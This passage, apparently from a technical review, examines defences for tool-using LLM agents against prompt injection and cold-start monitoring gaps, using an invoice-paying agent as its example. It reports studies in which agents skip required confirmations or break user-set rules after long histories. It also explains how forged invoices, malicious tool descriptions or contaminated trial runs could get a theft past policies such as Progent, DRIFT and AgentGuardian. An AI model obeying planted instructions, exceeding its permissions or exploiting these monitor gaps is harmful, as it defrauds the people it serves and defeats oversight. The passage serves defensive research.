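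Whatever causes the gap, training can remove or reverse it. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples that included refusals of harmful tool requests. The fine-tuned model was safest at the start, at 91.4%, and fell to 82.4% after five ordinary tasks. Its score on a test of multi-step tasks also fell from 64% to 17%, which made it nearly useless as an agent. Qwen3.5-9B had almost no gap when given the safety instruction. These exceptions make it hard to accept the researchers' claim that the gap is a general property of models trained to follow instructions.

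### Warming up an agent

The researchers propose a warm-up as a remedy. The agent completes five to ten ordinary tasks at the start of each session, and the operator keeps that conversation in the agent's context when real users arrive.

The warm-up did little harm to usefulness. After 20 tasks, average scores rose by 0.1 points on the multi-step test and 0.6 points on API-Bank. Changes for individual models ranged from a 3-point fall to an 8-point rise.

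Sun and colleagues say that warming up an agent with practice tasks takes almost no extra computing, but that depends on how many requests each session handles. Ten practice tasks add little to a session with hundreds of requests. If a company opens a new session for every invoice, so that a planted instruction in one email can't affect the next payment, a ten-task warm-up means eleven times the work. The company would also need a test copy of its payment system so that the practice tasks don't pay real suppliers.

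Another version inserts the ordinary requests with blank replies, so the agent doesn't have to do the tasks. This is riskier, since it raised most models' safe rates on AgentHarm but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 65% to 49%.

The safety instruction adds even less overhead: two sentences telling the model to prioritise user safety and politely refuse requests that seem harmful. For six of the seven models, it brought the safe rate on the first request above the rate after 20 warm-up tasks or within four percentage points of it. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 15% with the instruction and 58% after the warm-up. The researchers don't report how the instruction affects ordinary work, but a company could reasonably try it first and add a warm-up if it still finds a gap in its own tests.

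### How far the finding extends

In SODA, every harmful request comes from the user. The thief in the invoice example isn't a user, so SODA's results don't show whether a warm-up would help against prompt injection.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, comes closer to that question by planting instructions in the output of different tool calls within a task. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, obeyed in 12 of 20 trials when the instruction was in the first output and in none of 20 when it was in the fourth. Most of the drop occurred because the agent finished before reaching the instruction. In trials where the agent did reach it, the agent obeyed 12 times out of 18 at the first output and 6 out of 19 at later ones. This weakly suggests that earlier steps help the agent resist, but the sample is tiny and those steps belonged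 to the same task.

No other group appears to have published a replication of SODA. The closest independent check is *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), which studied chat without tools. Dai and Patel filled the earlier conversation with examples of a model answering harmful questions and varied how many harmless exchanges accompanied them. More harmless exchanges made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to answer a new harmful question, had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B, and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to answer.

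Sun and colleagues didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT, because of the cost, because they couldn't access the hidden states, and because external filters might block harmful requests before they reached the model. Other studies of closed models suggest that an ordinary history can make an agent less safe.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. They then gave the transcripts to the same models in new sessions, with high-stakes tasks that called for a check before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time without any history, but 10% to 60% of the time with a transcript, depending on the model and type of task. A warm-up in which a manager says "just pay it, no need to ask me" might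 teach the invoice agent to pay a changed account without checking.

A long history can also make an agent less likely to follow its rules. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a user set a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting emails, and later returned to the task without repeating the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases after a short history and 12.4% after a long one. When the user restated the rule after a long history, the rate was 1.0%. An operator who uses a warm-up should therefore put the company's rules after it, or repeat them there.

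Very long contexts have less predictable effects. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% (the paper gives both figures), and GPT-5's stayed high. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, so confusion may explain some of the change. A ten-task warm-up should be far shorter than 200,000 tokens, but a session that runs for weeks might reach that length.

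### Why a warm-up can't supply a baseline

Even a perfect warm-up would not solve the deployment-level cold start. A warm-up changes how the model responds to a request, but a monitor needs a record of the agent's normal work. The warm-up does produce traces, but only of tasks the operator chose in advance, which include none of the odd invoices or month-end rushes of real use. A supervised trial run on real work would provide a better record.

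Ten warm-up tasks are also too few to set a useful alarm threshold. If the company saves one warm-up and replays it in every session, a hundred sessions still provide only the same ten warm-up runs. The warm-up therefore gives the monitor no added basis for stopping the invoice agent when it schedules its first payment to the account ending 9051.

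## Writing rules from the task and the tools before the first run

A company can have a security policy for an agent on its first day if it derives the rules from something other than traces of past runs. Rules for ordinary software can come from the program's code. For agents, researchers have used tool descriptions, the user's request and, when several agents work together, descriptions of each agent's job.

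### Computing a policy from code

Forrest and colleagues had to run a mail program on 112 artificial messages to learn which system calls it makes. In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), David Wagner and Drew Dean showed how to build a similar model without running the program. Their method reads the source code and finds every place where the program can make a system call. It then follows the branches and function calls between those places to map which calls can come next at each point. A monitor raises an alarm if the running program makes a call that isn't on the map.

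Every legitimate run follows a path through the code, so the map includes that path, even if it is rarely taken. Unlike a learned database, the method should raise no false alarms, except in unusual cases such as programs that modify their own code.

The simplest maps are too loose, though. If two parts of a program call the same function, a simple map lets the program enter the function from one part and return to the other, which real code never does. Wagner and Dean's more exact version ruled this out but could be very slow. Giffin's *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (2004) describes a model that is about ten times as precise as a simple map and runs at a similar speed. It also recovers 32% to 69% more of the calls' arguments than earlier techniques.

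None of this helps with the invoice agent, whose only fixed code is the loop that carries out the model's tool calls. Analyzing that loop would show only that the agent may call any tool, with any arguments, in any order. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an Android app, whose developer chooses permissions for a fixed purpose and whose code shows why the app needs each one.

One defence, CaMeL (2025), has the model write a program for the whole task before it reads any outside material. Conventional tools can then analyse that program. This works only if the model can plan the whole task in advance.

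### Rules that a developer writes once

The most direct substitute for code analysis is a person who knows what the tools are for. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare an argument with a number, check it against a list or match it to a text pattern. A developer could give the invoice agent these rules:

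- Allow "read email" in the invoice inbox.
- Allow "look up purchase order".
- Allow "schedule payment" if the supplier is Norwood Paper and the account is the one ending 3306, with a similar rule for every other supplier in the register.
- Forbid "schedule payment" if the amount is over $5,000.
- Allow "send email" if the recipient's address is in the supplier register.

When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first. If no rule matches, as with the payment to the account ending 9051, it blocks the call. By default, it then sends the agent an error message explaining the refusal, so the agent can try something else. The developer can also have it end the run or ask the user.

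These rules compare arguments with fixed values, so they can't require a payment to match the purchase order the agent just looked up. They would allow a $4,900 payment to Norwood Paper's real account even if the order was for $1,840.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes policies that also cover the order of calls and where their arguments come from. For the invoice agent, the policy could require a purchase order lookup before any payment and reject an account number that came from an email. Such a policy can also stop an agent from holding two permissions at once that would be dangerous together.

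The researchers wrote their policies from the tools' specifications and the descriptions of the users' tasks, then froze the policies before testing, which kept them from adjusting the policies to fit the results. But the test used those same tasks, and a company writing rules for next month's invoices can't read descriptions of its tasks in advance.

A program that reliably enforces rules also enforces any mistakes in them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still leads to a wrong decision, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's dependence on hand-written policies for the same reason. If the thief persuades a clerk to add the account ending 9051 to the register, the payment complies with the policy.

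### Rules that a model writes for each request

A fixed policy has to allow everything any task might need, so an agent asked only to summarise the day's invoices would still have permission to pay them. Several systems therefore have a language model write a narrower policy for each request. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent, "Pay the invoice Norwood Paper sent today if it matches the purchase order, and tell them the payment date."

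Progent can also have a model write the first policy from the request and the list of tools, before the agent does anything. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's output. If it might, the model reads the output and proposes a new policy.

An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

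*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow anything the old one blocked unless the change is approved, either by a person or through a setting the company has chosen.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading other emails and posting to Slack. This change requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which doesn't require approval. One of the other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this fools the model, sending email would require a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

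The invoice request is harder to protect because it doesn't mention an account number. The model might first write a policy that allows a payment to any account, then restrict payments to the account ending 9051 after the agent reads the forged invoice. Because the new policy allows less than the old one, the solver would accept it without anyone's approval. The check prevents permissions from growing unnoticed, but it can't fix a first policy that was too broad.

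If the first policy left payments out, adding them later would need approval. A standing rule that forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier register is more dependable. Progent lets a company add such rules, and no policy written for a single task can override them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, have the model commit to more in advance. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planner writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, along with a checklist of where each argument should come from. For the invoice request, it might look like this:

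| Step | Tool | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email | Sender is Norwood Paper; date is today |
| 2 | Look up purchase order | Order number comes from step 1 |
| 3 | Schedule payment | Amount comes from step 2; account comes from step 1 |
| 4 | Send email | Recipient is the sender in step 1 |

The weak point in the invoice example is the account number at step 3. The agent can get it only from the email, so the planner has to name the email as the source, and a payment to the thief's account fits the plan. If the company added a tool that looks up accounts in the supplier register, the planner could name the register as the source, and the forged number would fail the check. Adding such a tool may improve security more than a better planner would.

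DRIFT allows a tool call that wasn't in the plan if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts someone outside, another model checks whether the call still serves the user's request. That model receives the request, the planned sequence and the actual sequence, but not the emails, so text planted in them can't influence it directly. If it rejects the call, DRIFT asks the user. The email to the outside address at step 5 of the hijacked run would go through this process. Before the agent stores a tool's output, DRIFT's injection isolator removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

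Other systems automate different parts of the work. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from the tools' specifications. MiniScope, described in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), arranges permissions into hierarchies.

### A map based on job descriptions

When several agents work together, their roles show which of them should interact. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for such systems and includes an explicit plan for its cold start. Before the system runs, the monitor reads the agents' roles, tasks and tool descriptions and maps every permitted connection. A language model then predicts what normal and abnormal activity will look like for each role, and security experts correct its predictions.

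Suppose the company splits the invoice agent into a reader, a payer and a correspondent. The reader handles emails and purchase orders, the payer schedules payments and the correspondent writes to suppliers. The policy would then contain two normal routes:

- Reader, payer, correspondent: for an invoice that matches its order.
- Reader, correspondent: for an invoice with a missing order number.

An instruction from the correspondent to the payer would fit neither route. The researchers found that treating every unpredicted route as an attack would cause too many false alarms. The model therefore also predicts specific attack routes, such as one that takes a purchase order from the reader to the correspondent and then to an outside address.

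The map wouldn't stop the theft, which follows the first normal route. He and colleagues met the same problem in a case study of an email assistant. Both attacks took routes that ordinary emails also take, so the monitor also had to look for planted instructions and unauthorised recipients. It detected both attacks, along with one on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. The evaluation consists of only two case studies, so it provides no attack success or task completion rates to compare with those of Progent and DRIFT.

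### Results on simulated tasks

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Progent and DRIFT on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which a tool's output contains planted instructions. Each cell shows the figure for the undefended agent, then the figure for the defended one.

| Defence | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
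|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | GPT-4o | 51.7% → 1.7% | 70.9% → 71.6% | 55.4% → 62.0% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% | 48.3% → 50.9% |
| DRIFT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% → 1.5% | 78.3% → 73.4% | 52.8% → 64.2% |
| DRIFT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.8% → 3.3% | 58.2% → 52.3% | 45.6% → 42.4% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 51.7% → 2.2% | 70.9% → 76.3% | 55.4% → 61.2% |
| Progent | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 9.4% | 63.6% → 54.7% | 48.3% → 45.6% |

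All four models are from 2024, so the figures for undefended agents are out of date. Shi and colleagues also tested a 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4. Only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against it without a defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

Shi and colleagues report that, in their own tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with no loss in completed tasks. They automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%. However, the model only had to decide about the risky tools, because the researchers had already added a rule allowing harmless ones that only read data.

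They also left out two attacks in which planted text persuades an agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because the task requires the agent to book a hotel. The invoice theft is similar, since the agent needs permission to make a payment. The banking results suggest that this weakness matters in practice. With GPT-4o, DRIFT let through 4.9% of attacks on banking tasks, its worst result in the four fields, compared with 68.8% when there was no defence.

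On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another benchmark, which has ten scenarios, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% in its creators' tests with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues measured 8.0% for Progent and 8.5% for DRIFT, and the agent completed about 78% of tasks with either defence when it was not under attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rates were 15.8% for Progent and 4.8% for DRIFT. They suggest that DRIFT works better with a weak model because the model has to answer easier questions, such as whether a tool only reads data, while Progent needs it to write a complete policy. Li and colleagues built DRIFT and were testing a rival to it, but their explanation is plausible.

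A much simpler defence, the "tool filter", also did fairly well. A model lists the tools that a task needs and hides the rest from the agent. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, this cut successful attacks to 7.6%, and the agent completed 50.4% of tasks under attack, about the same as with DRIFT. It needed only a fifth as much text processing as DRIFT. But the filter doesn't restrict the arguments the agent gives to a tool, so it would let the invoice agent pay any account.

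### Requests that leave the steps open

A plan written before the agent reads anything can't include steps that depend on what it reads. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by running DRIFT's planner without the component that allows departures from the plan. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 2.1%, but the task completion rate without any attack also fell, from 63.6% to 43.2%. Completion dropped sharply on tasks that needed three or more tool calls.

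Allowing departures raised completion to 58.5% but also raised the attack rate to 5.4%. Adding the injection isolator then reduced the attack rate to 1.4%. The isolator alone cut it to 9.0%, so a good part of DRIFT's protection doesn't depend on having a policy.

Some requests barely describe the task. The researchers found six in AgentDojo that resemble "do what this email says". The agent completed 25.7% of these with no defence, 17.8% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. With DRIFT, it therefore fails at about three in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, a loss that Li and colleagues call minor. They also tried AgentDyn, a harder benchmark of open-ended tasks that several of them helped to create. Every defence there either let through many attacks or blocked much of the legitimate work, and the agent again completed nothing with CaMeL.

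A company could easily give the invoice agent a request like "deal with today's supplier emails". One email might contain an invoice, another a complaint and a third a change of address. A policy written from that request has to either allow almost everything or stop the agent repeatedly.

The right policy may not be clear. *OverAct* (2026) describes a benchmark of 720 requests, worded precisely, moderately precisely or vaguely, each with a minimal set of tools. Two annotators agreed closely on those sets. Human raters judged most of the agents' additional tool calls to be unwanted or neutral, but they agreed with the benchmark most on the precise requests. People are presumably less sure which extra steps they would mind when a request is vague.

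Even a good plan can go out of date during a run. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that a permitted call may rest on evidence that is no longer true. If the buyer cancels the purchase order between steps 2 and 3, the invoice agent's payment still satisfies every rule.

### Tool descriptions that mislead the rule writer

Progent and DRIFT assume that the first policy is safe from planted instructions, because the model writes it before the agent reads any outside data. But the model does read the tools' descriptions, which often come from other companies. Christodorescu and colleagues note that these descriptions, and the add-ons that users install, are instructions from outside. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

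Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones, and the model included them in the policy. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded. For the invoice agent, a tool called "verify supplier payment" might send each invoice to a thief, and a policy writer would have good reason to allow it.

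An honest description can also permit too much. He and colleagues studied an email assistant whose instructions told one agent to reply to routine emails and forward them "if necessary". An attacker's email asked the agent to forward a message containing a malicious link, and it did. A policy based on those instructions would have allowed the agent to forward the message.

### How often generated permissions are wrong

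Attack tests measure a generated policy's accuracy only indirectly, because an excessive permission does no visible harm until an attacker uses it. Several 2026 studies instead compare the permissions models choose with the ones tasks need.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) is the most detailed study. It uses 600 descriptions of office tasks at an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it requires. Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of permissions and six worked examples, then tested it on 100 tasks. Noyan also tested a much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, after training it on 500 labelled tasks.

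| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks missing at least one necessary permission | 11% | 21% |

The Haiku results are the better guide to a cold start, because a company with a new agent is unlikely to have 500 labelled tasks. If the invoice agent had the same error rates, about ten of its 25 weekly requests would get an unnecessary permission, and about three would lack a necessary one.

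A company can adjust how confident the model must be before it grants a permission, but this mostly trades missing permissions for unnecessary ones, or the reverse. At one setting, Haiku granted every necessary permission for 89% of tasks. A looser setting raised this only to 90%, while the risk from unnecessary permissions, weighted by how dangerous each one was, more than doubled. Before the experiments, Noyan set a minimum standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that on average at least 90% of the permissions granted were correct. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

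Permissions to read databases and to send email outside the company accounted for about half of RoBERTa's remaining risk. These are the two permissions an attacker needs to steal data. The 15 permissions don't cover details such as account numbers, so even a model with a perfect score could have let the invoice agent pay the thief.

Other studies also find errors in both directions. *Trust Is Not a Score* and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) both report that, on the AuthBench benchmark, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they didn't. A model that made only one of these errors would be easier to correct.

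*FORTIS* (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose the least powerful option sufficient for a task. Tu and Tu report that the models often chose more power than they needed, especially when requests were incomplete. But unlike Progent, FORTIS didn't tell the models to minimise their permissions, so they might do better as policy writers.

Models may be better at judging a specific action than at predicting permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) checks whether an action goes beyond what the user's task needs. Of the actions it flagged, 93.5% were excessive, and it found 93.1% of all the excessive ones. A policy writer has no specific action to judge, because it has to decide before the agent proposes anything.

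Judging each permission separately can also miss dangerous combinations. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders and email suppliers, but together these permissions let it send a purchase order to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the field's main unsolved problems. Forbidding the pair would also stop the agent's normal work. Noyan tried rules that forbid combinations, derived from the company's written policy. In three departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk from the permissions that staff roles allowed, but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks.

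### Asking a person

The usual way to handle uncertain rules is to have someone check them. Progent stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo when a person reviewed the first policy and every request for wider permissions. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients, whereas a real clerk may not know that the account ending 9051 is malicious.

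Only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, which seems manageable, but people may still approve such requests out of habit. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Li and colleagues assumed the opposite behavior when they tested DRIFT, counting every question to the user as a refusal. With real users, the agent would probably complete more tasks, and more attacks would probably succeed.

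A reviewer needs information that the agent doesn't have. If the invoice agent asks, "May I pay $1,840 to Norwood Paper?", the clerk will probably say yes. If the question also shows that the bank account differs from the one in the supplier register, the clerk can phone the supplier on a number already on file.

Tests before the agent starts work can also reveal some unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that removes one permission at a time and reruns the task from the same starting point. If the agent still succeeds, it didn't need that permission for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent might have failed anyway. Two permissions can also each be unnecessary only while the agent has the other, so the company can't safely remove every permission the test flags. For the invoice agent, such a test would probably show that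 paying Norwood Paper doesn't require permission to email strangers. It wouldn't show which permissions the agent needs for disputed invoices or credit notes unless someone included those cases.

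## Learning a policy from a trial run

A company can also create the missing history before it releases an agent. In a trial run, staff supervise the agent's work, record its traces and turn them into a security policy. The company enforces this policy from the first day of full use. For the invoice agent, two clerks might spend a fortnight giving it invoices and checking every payment it schedules before any money moves.

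### Learning modes in operating systems

System administrators have used trial runs to create policies for ordinary programs for more than twenty years. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) introduced Systrace, which records a program's system calls and their arguments during a training run and adds a rule permitting each call that the policy doesn't yet cover. In later runs, Systrace either prompts the user about calls outside the policy or refuses them. Policies for programs that generate random file names need editing by hand.

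AppArmor, a security system for Linux, has a "complain mode" that lets a program break its rules but logs each violation. SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* tells administrators to exercise the program, which can take days or weeks, and then turn the log into rules. They repeat these steps, review the result and switch to enforcement. SELinux, another Linux security system, can also log a single program's violations without blocking them. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* says administrators previously had to stop enforcement on the whole machine to do this. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* warns that rules made from such a log still need checking because they may allow more access than the program requires.

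If a program's code doesn't change, the trial can be very short. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) describes automatic tests on eight containers, which are applications packaged with everything they need to run. No new system calls appeared after the first two minutes. The resulting policies allowed 66 to 105 system calls, while the default policy allowed more than 300. They raised no false alarms when the researchers tried the containers' core functions.

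An agent's calls keep changing because it receives new names, addresses and amounts every day. A policy that permitted only the exact calls in the trial would block most of its later work, so the program that writes the policy has to generalise from those calls.

### How AgentGuardian builds a policy

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a policy for an agent from a trial run. During the trial, the system records the prompts sent to the model, the model's written reasoning and its outputs, which show the tools the agent called and their inputs. It then writes a separate policy for each combination of agent and tool. For example, a research agent and an IT support agent may both have a "read file" tool, but only the IT support agent should use it to open system settings.

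The first part of the policy is a graph of the orders in which the agent may call tools. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the agent called the second directly after the first in at least one trial run. In live use, AgentGuardian treats any call that doesn't follow a path in the graph as a violation.

If every run in the invoice agent's trial resembled the normal run in the first section, the graph would contain one path: read email, look up purchase order, schedule payment, send email. Like the pair count applied to this agent earlier, the graph would allow the theft. It would also block a legitimate request for a missing order number, unless the trial had included an invoice without one.

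The second part of the policy restricts the inputs to each tool. AgentGuardian first converts every call in the trial into a list of 150 numbers, known as an embedding:

| What the numbers represent | How many |
|---|---|
| The tool's input | 64 |
| The model's reasoning | 32 |
| The result of the task | 32 |
| The type of tool | 16 |
| Measurements: input length, output length, earliest hour, latest hour, idle time, processing time | 6 |

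The first four rows represent text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. AgentGuardian then groups calls with similar embeddings into clusters. In the paper's example, a travel agent's requests about New York, Washington and Chicago might start as three clusters and then merge into "Cities in the USA". A policy based on the merged cluster could accept Boston, even if nobody asked about Boston in the trial.

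AgentGuardian uses the embedding only to sort the calls. It writes the rules from the original inputs in each cluster, drafting text patterns based on their shared beginnings and endings. A pattern might accept any email address that ends in the company's domain. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the drafts into a smaller set that should still cover all the legitimate inputs. For the measurements, AgentGuardian permits any value from the lowest to the highest in the cluster.

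The final policy combines the two parts. AgentGuardian allows a call to a tool when:

(the path to the tool is in the graph) AND (*R*₁ OR *R*₂ OR … OR *R*ₖ)

Each *R* is the rule for one cluster. A call satisfies it if the input matches that cluster's text pattern and every measurement falls within that cluster's range. A call needs a permitted path and must satisfy at least one cluster's rule. Matching the text pattern of one cluster and the range of another is not enough.

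Abaev and colleagues publish a sample policy for a research agent's "read file" tool. In simplified form, with "…" standing for any text without spaces, it reads:

| Part of the policy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 07:33 to 20:25 |
| Text sent to the model | 9,318 tokens |
| Text the model writes | 124 tokens |
| Pause between events | 9.8 seconds |
| Time since the run began | 9.8 seconds |
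| File path | ./Cars/….txt, or ./AI/ai-…-2025.txt, or ./….txt |
| Earlier calls | "List files", then any number of "read file" calls |

The researchers say this policy limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders. But the third file path accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces, which makes the first two paths redundant and would also let the agent open ./Payroll/salaries.txt. The trial may have included a file outside both folders, which the pattern writer then generalised too far. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the first two paths look strict enough.

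AgentGuardian would probably fail to stop the invoice theft for a similar reason. If the trial covered a dozen suppliers, their account numbers would have little in common except their format, so the natural pattern would be "any account number". The six measurements don't include payment amounts. The policy would need a pattern that covers both arguments together to tie each supplier to its own account, and the method doesn't guarantee one.

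*TraceAegis* (2025), which also learns rules from agents' traces, faced both kinds of attack during a technology company's internal security test. A planted instruction made a code-checking agent swap the last two of its five stages, a change that a graph of tool orders can catch. Another attack kept the order but replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection, and only a check on the tool's input could catch that replacement.

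### Results with two applications

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications that use GPT-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer problems. For each one, they generated 100 benign inputs by varying details such as the topic or the name of the computer. AgentGuardian learned a policy from 60 of the resulting runs. The researchers then tested it on the other 40 and on 10 more that should violate the policy.

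| | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Benign runs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Benign runs that failed because of the model's own errors | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The miss rate is 10%, but 20 violations are too few to measure it well. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The false alarm rate is also 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 19%.

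The miss rate interval accounts only for sampling error, and it applies only if the 20 violations resemble the attacks a company will face. Some of them clearly don't. The published examples for the Knowledge Assistant include the email address "gracewilson@@mail" and a request for research from the year 2028, both of which an ordinary web form could reject. A thief would supply a working address, and a pattern that covers the benign examples, which include a Gmail address, might accept it. The IT Support examples are more realistic. In one, a user complains of a slow computer and asks the agent to run a command that lists every user on the network. IT Support was also the application in which AgentGuardian missed two violations.

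Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, some five or ten times longer than expected. The researchers had already allowed most measurements to reach twice the learned limit. The other half used tools in an order that hadn't come up in the trial. None of the rejections came from the text patterns, which may fit the inputs well or, as in the sample policy, accept nearly everything.

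The last row of the table counts runs in which the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. AgentGuardian flagged all six as violations, which the researchers count in its favour. For users, though, 14 of the 80 legitimate requests (17.5%) failed. At that rate, the invoice agent would leave four or five invoices a week for a clerk to handle.

Failures from the model's own errors rose from 6 to 37 with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. Abaev and colleagues warn that such errors also enter the traces and lead to worse policies. A company that runs its trial on a cheaper model may therefore get a policy that permits that model's mistakes.

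### Why ten runs gave a looser policy than sixty

The researchers also built policies from 10, 30 and 60 runs. For a tool that writes files, the text pattern from 10 runs accepted practically any text, while the one from 60 runs was much stricter. They had planned to test the policies from smaller samples on the remaining inputs, but gave up because the patterns from 10 runs matched everything.

A simple allow-list does the opposite, growing more permissive as it collects examples. AgentGuardian probably becomes stricter with more examples because it looks for features the inputs share. Ten file contents on ten topics share almost nothing, so the only pattern that covers them all is "any text". With 60 runs, some clusters have enough similar members to reveal a common structure.

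Other parts of the policy change in the opposite direction. As the trial gets longer, the graph can only gain arrows and the range of each measurement can only widen. As in the ranking method for alarm thresholds, a normal new run has at most a 1.6% chance of exceeding the highest of 60 earlier values. With six such limits, up to about 10% of legitimate runs could exceed at least one, although the doubled limits in the test would reduce this.

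A short trial can therefore produce a policy that is too loose about text and too strict about everything else. It might block a legitimate invoice because the purchase order system was slow that day, but allow a payment to the account ending 9051. The clerks would notice only the first error. Before enforcing a learned policy, a company could test it with a few calls that the policy should block, such as a payment to an account nobody has used, which would reveal the problem in this case.

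### Keeping the trial clean and realistic

AgentGuardian assumes that nothing malicious happens during the trial. Provos made the same assumption about Systrace and warned that the policy might permit undesirable actions if a program contains malicious code or handles malicious data.

Abaev and colleagues suggest two safeguards. IT staff can review unusual inputs, or the company can discard any input that appears fewer than a set number of times. The second safeguard also removes rare but legitimate work. In a 60-run trial of the invoice agent, a type of dispute that comes up once a week would appear two or three times, so a threshold of four would remove it. An attacker could also get past that threshold by sending the same forged invoice five times. Such deliberate contamination is easier when learning continues in live use.

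The requests in the trial must also resemble those that users make later. Provos recognised that a training run may not exercise every legitimate path through a program, and had Systrace prompt the user about the rest. AgentGuardian's test is weak evidence on this problem, because the 60 runs it learned from and the 40 it was tested on came from the same set of generated inputs. Real users would probably have set off more false alarms. The Good–Turing estimate can't detect the problem either, since it shows only how much of the testers' range of requests is still unseen, and users' requests may range more widely.

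These two requirements conflict. If the clerks write all the invoices for the trial, no outsider can plant anything in them, but the clerks won't think of every oddity found in suppliers' invoices. Real supplier emails would contain those oddities, but might also include a forged invoice.

### Filling a trial with simulated users

Writing hundreds of test requests by hand is slow, so many developers now have language models play the users. Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, does this to test new versions of its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 simulated conversations with 4,000 real ones, divided equally among four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The simulator, Snowglobe, is made by a company that employs two of the paper's authors. It also generates the tools' responses, so the agent never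 touches the bank's real systems.

The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones:

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote 50 words or fewer | 22.4% | 89.0% |
| Customer wrote 200 words or more | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer sent at most two messages | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer sent at least six messages | 55.0% | 24.0% |

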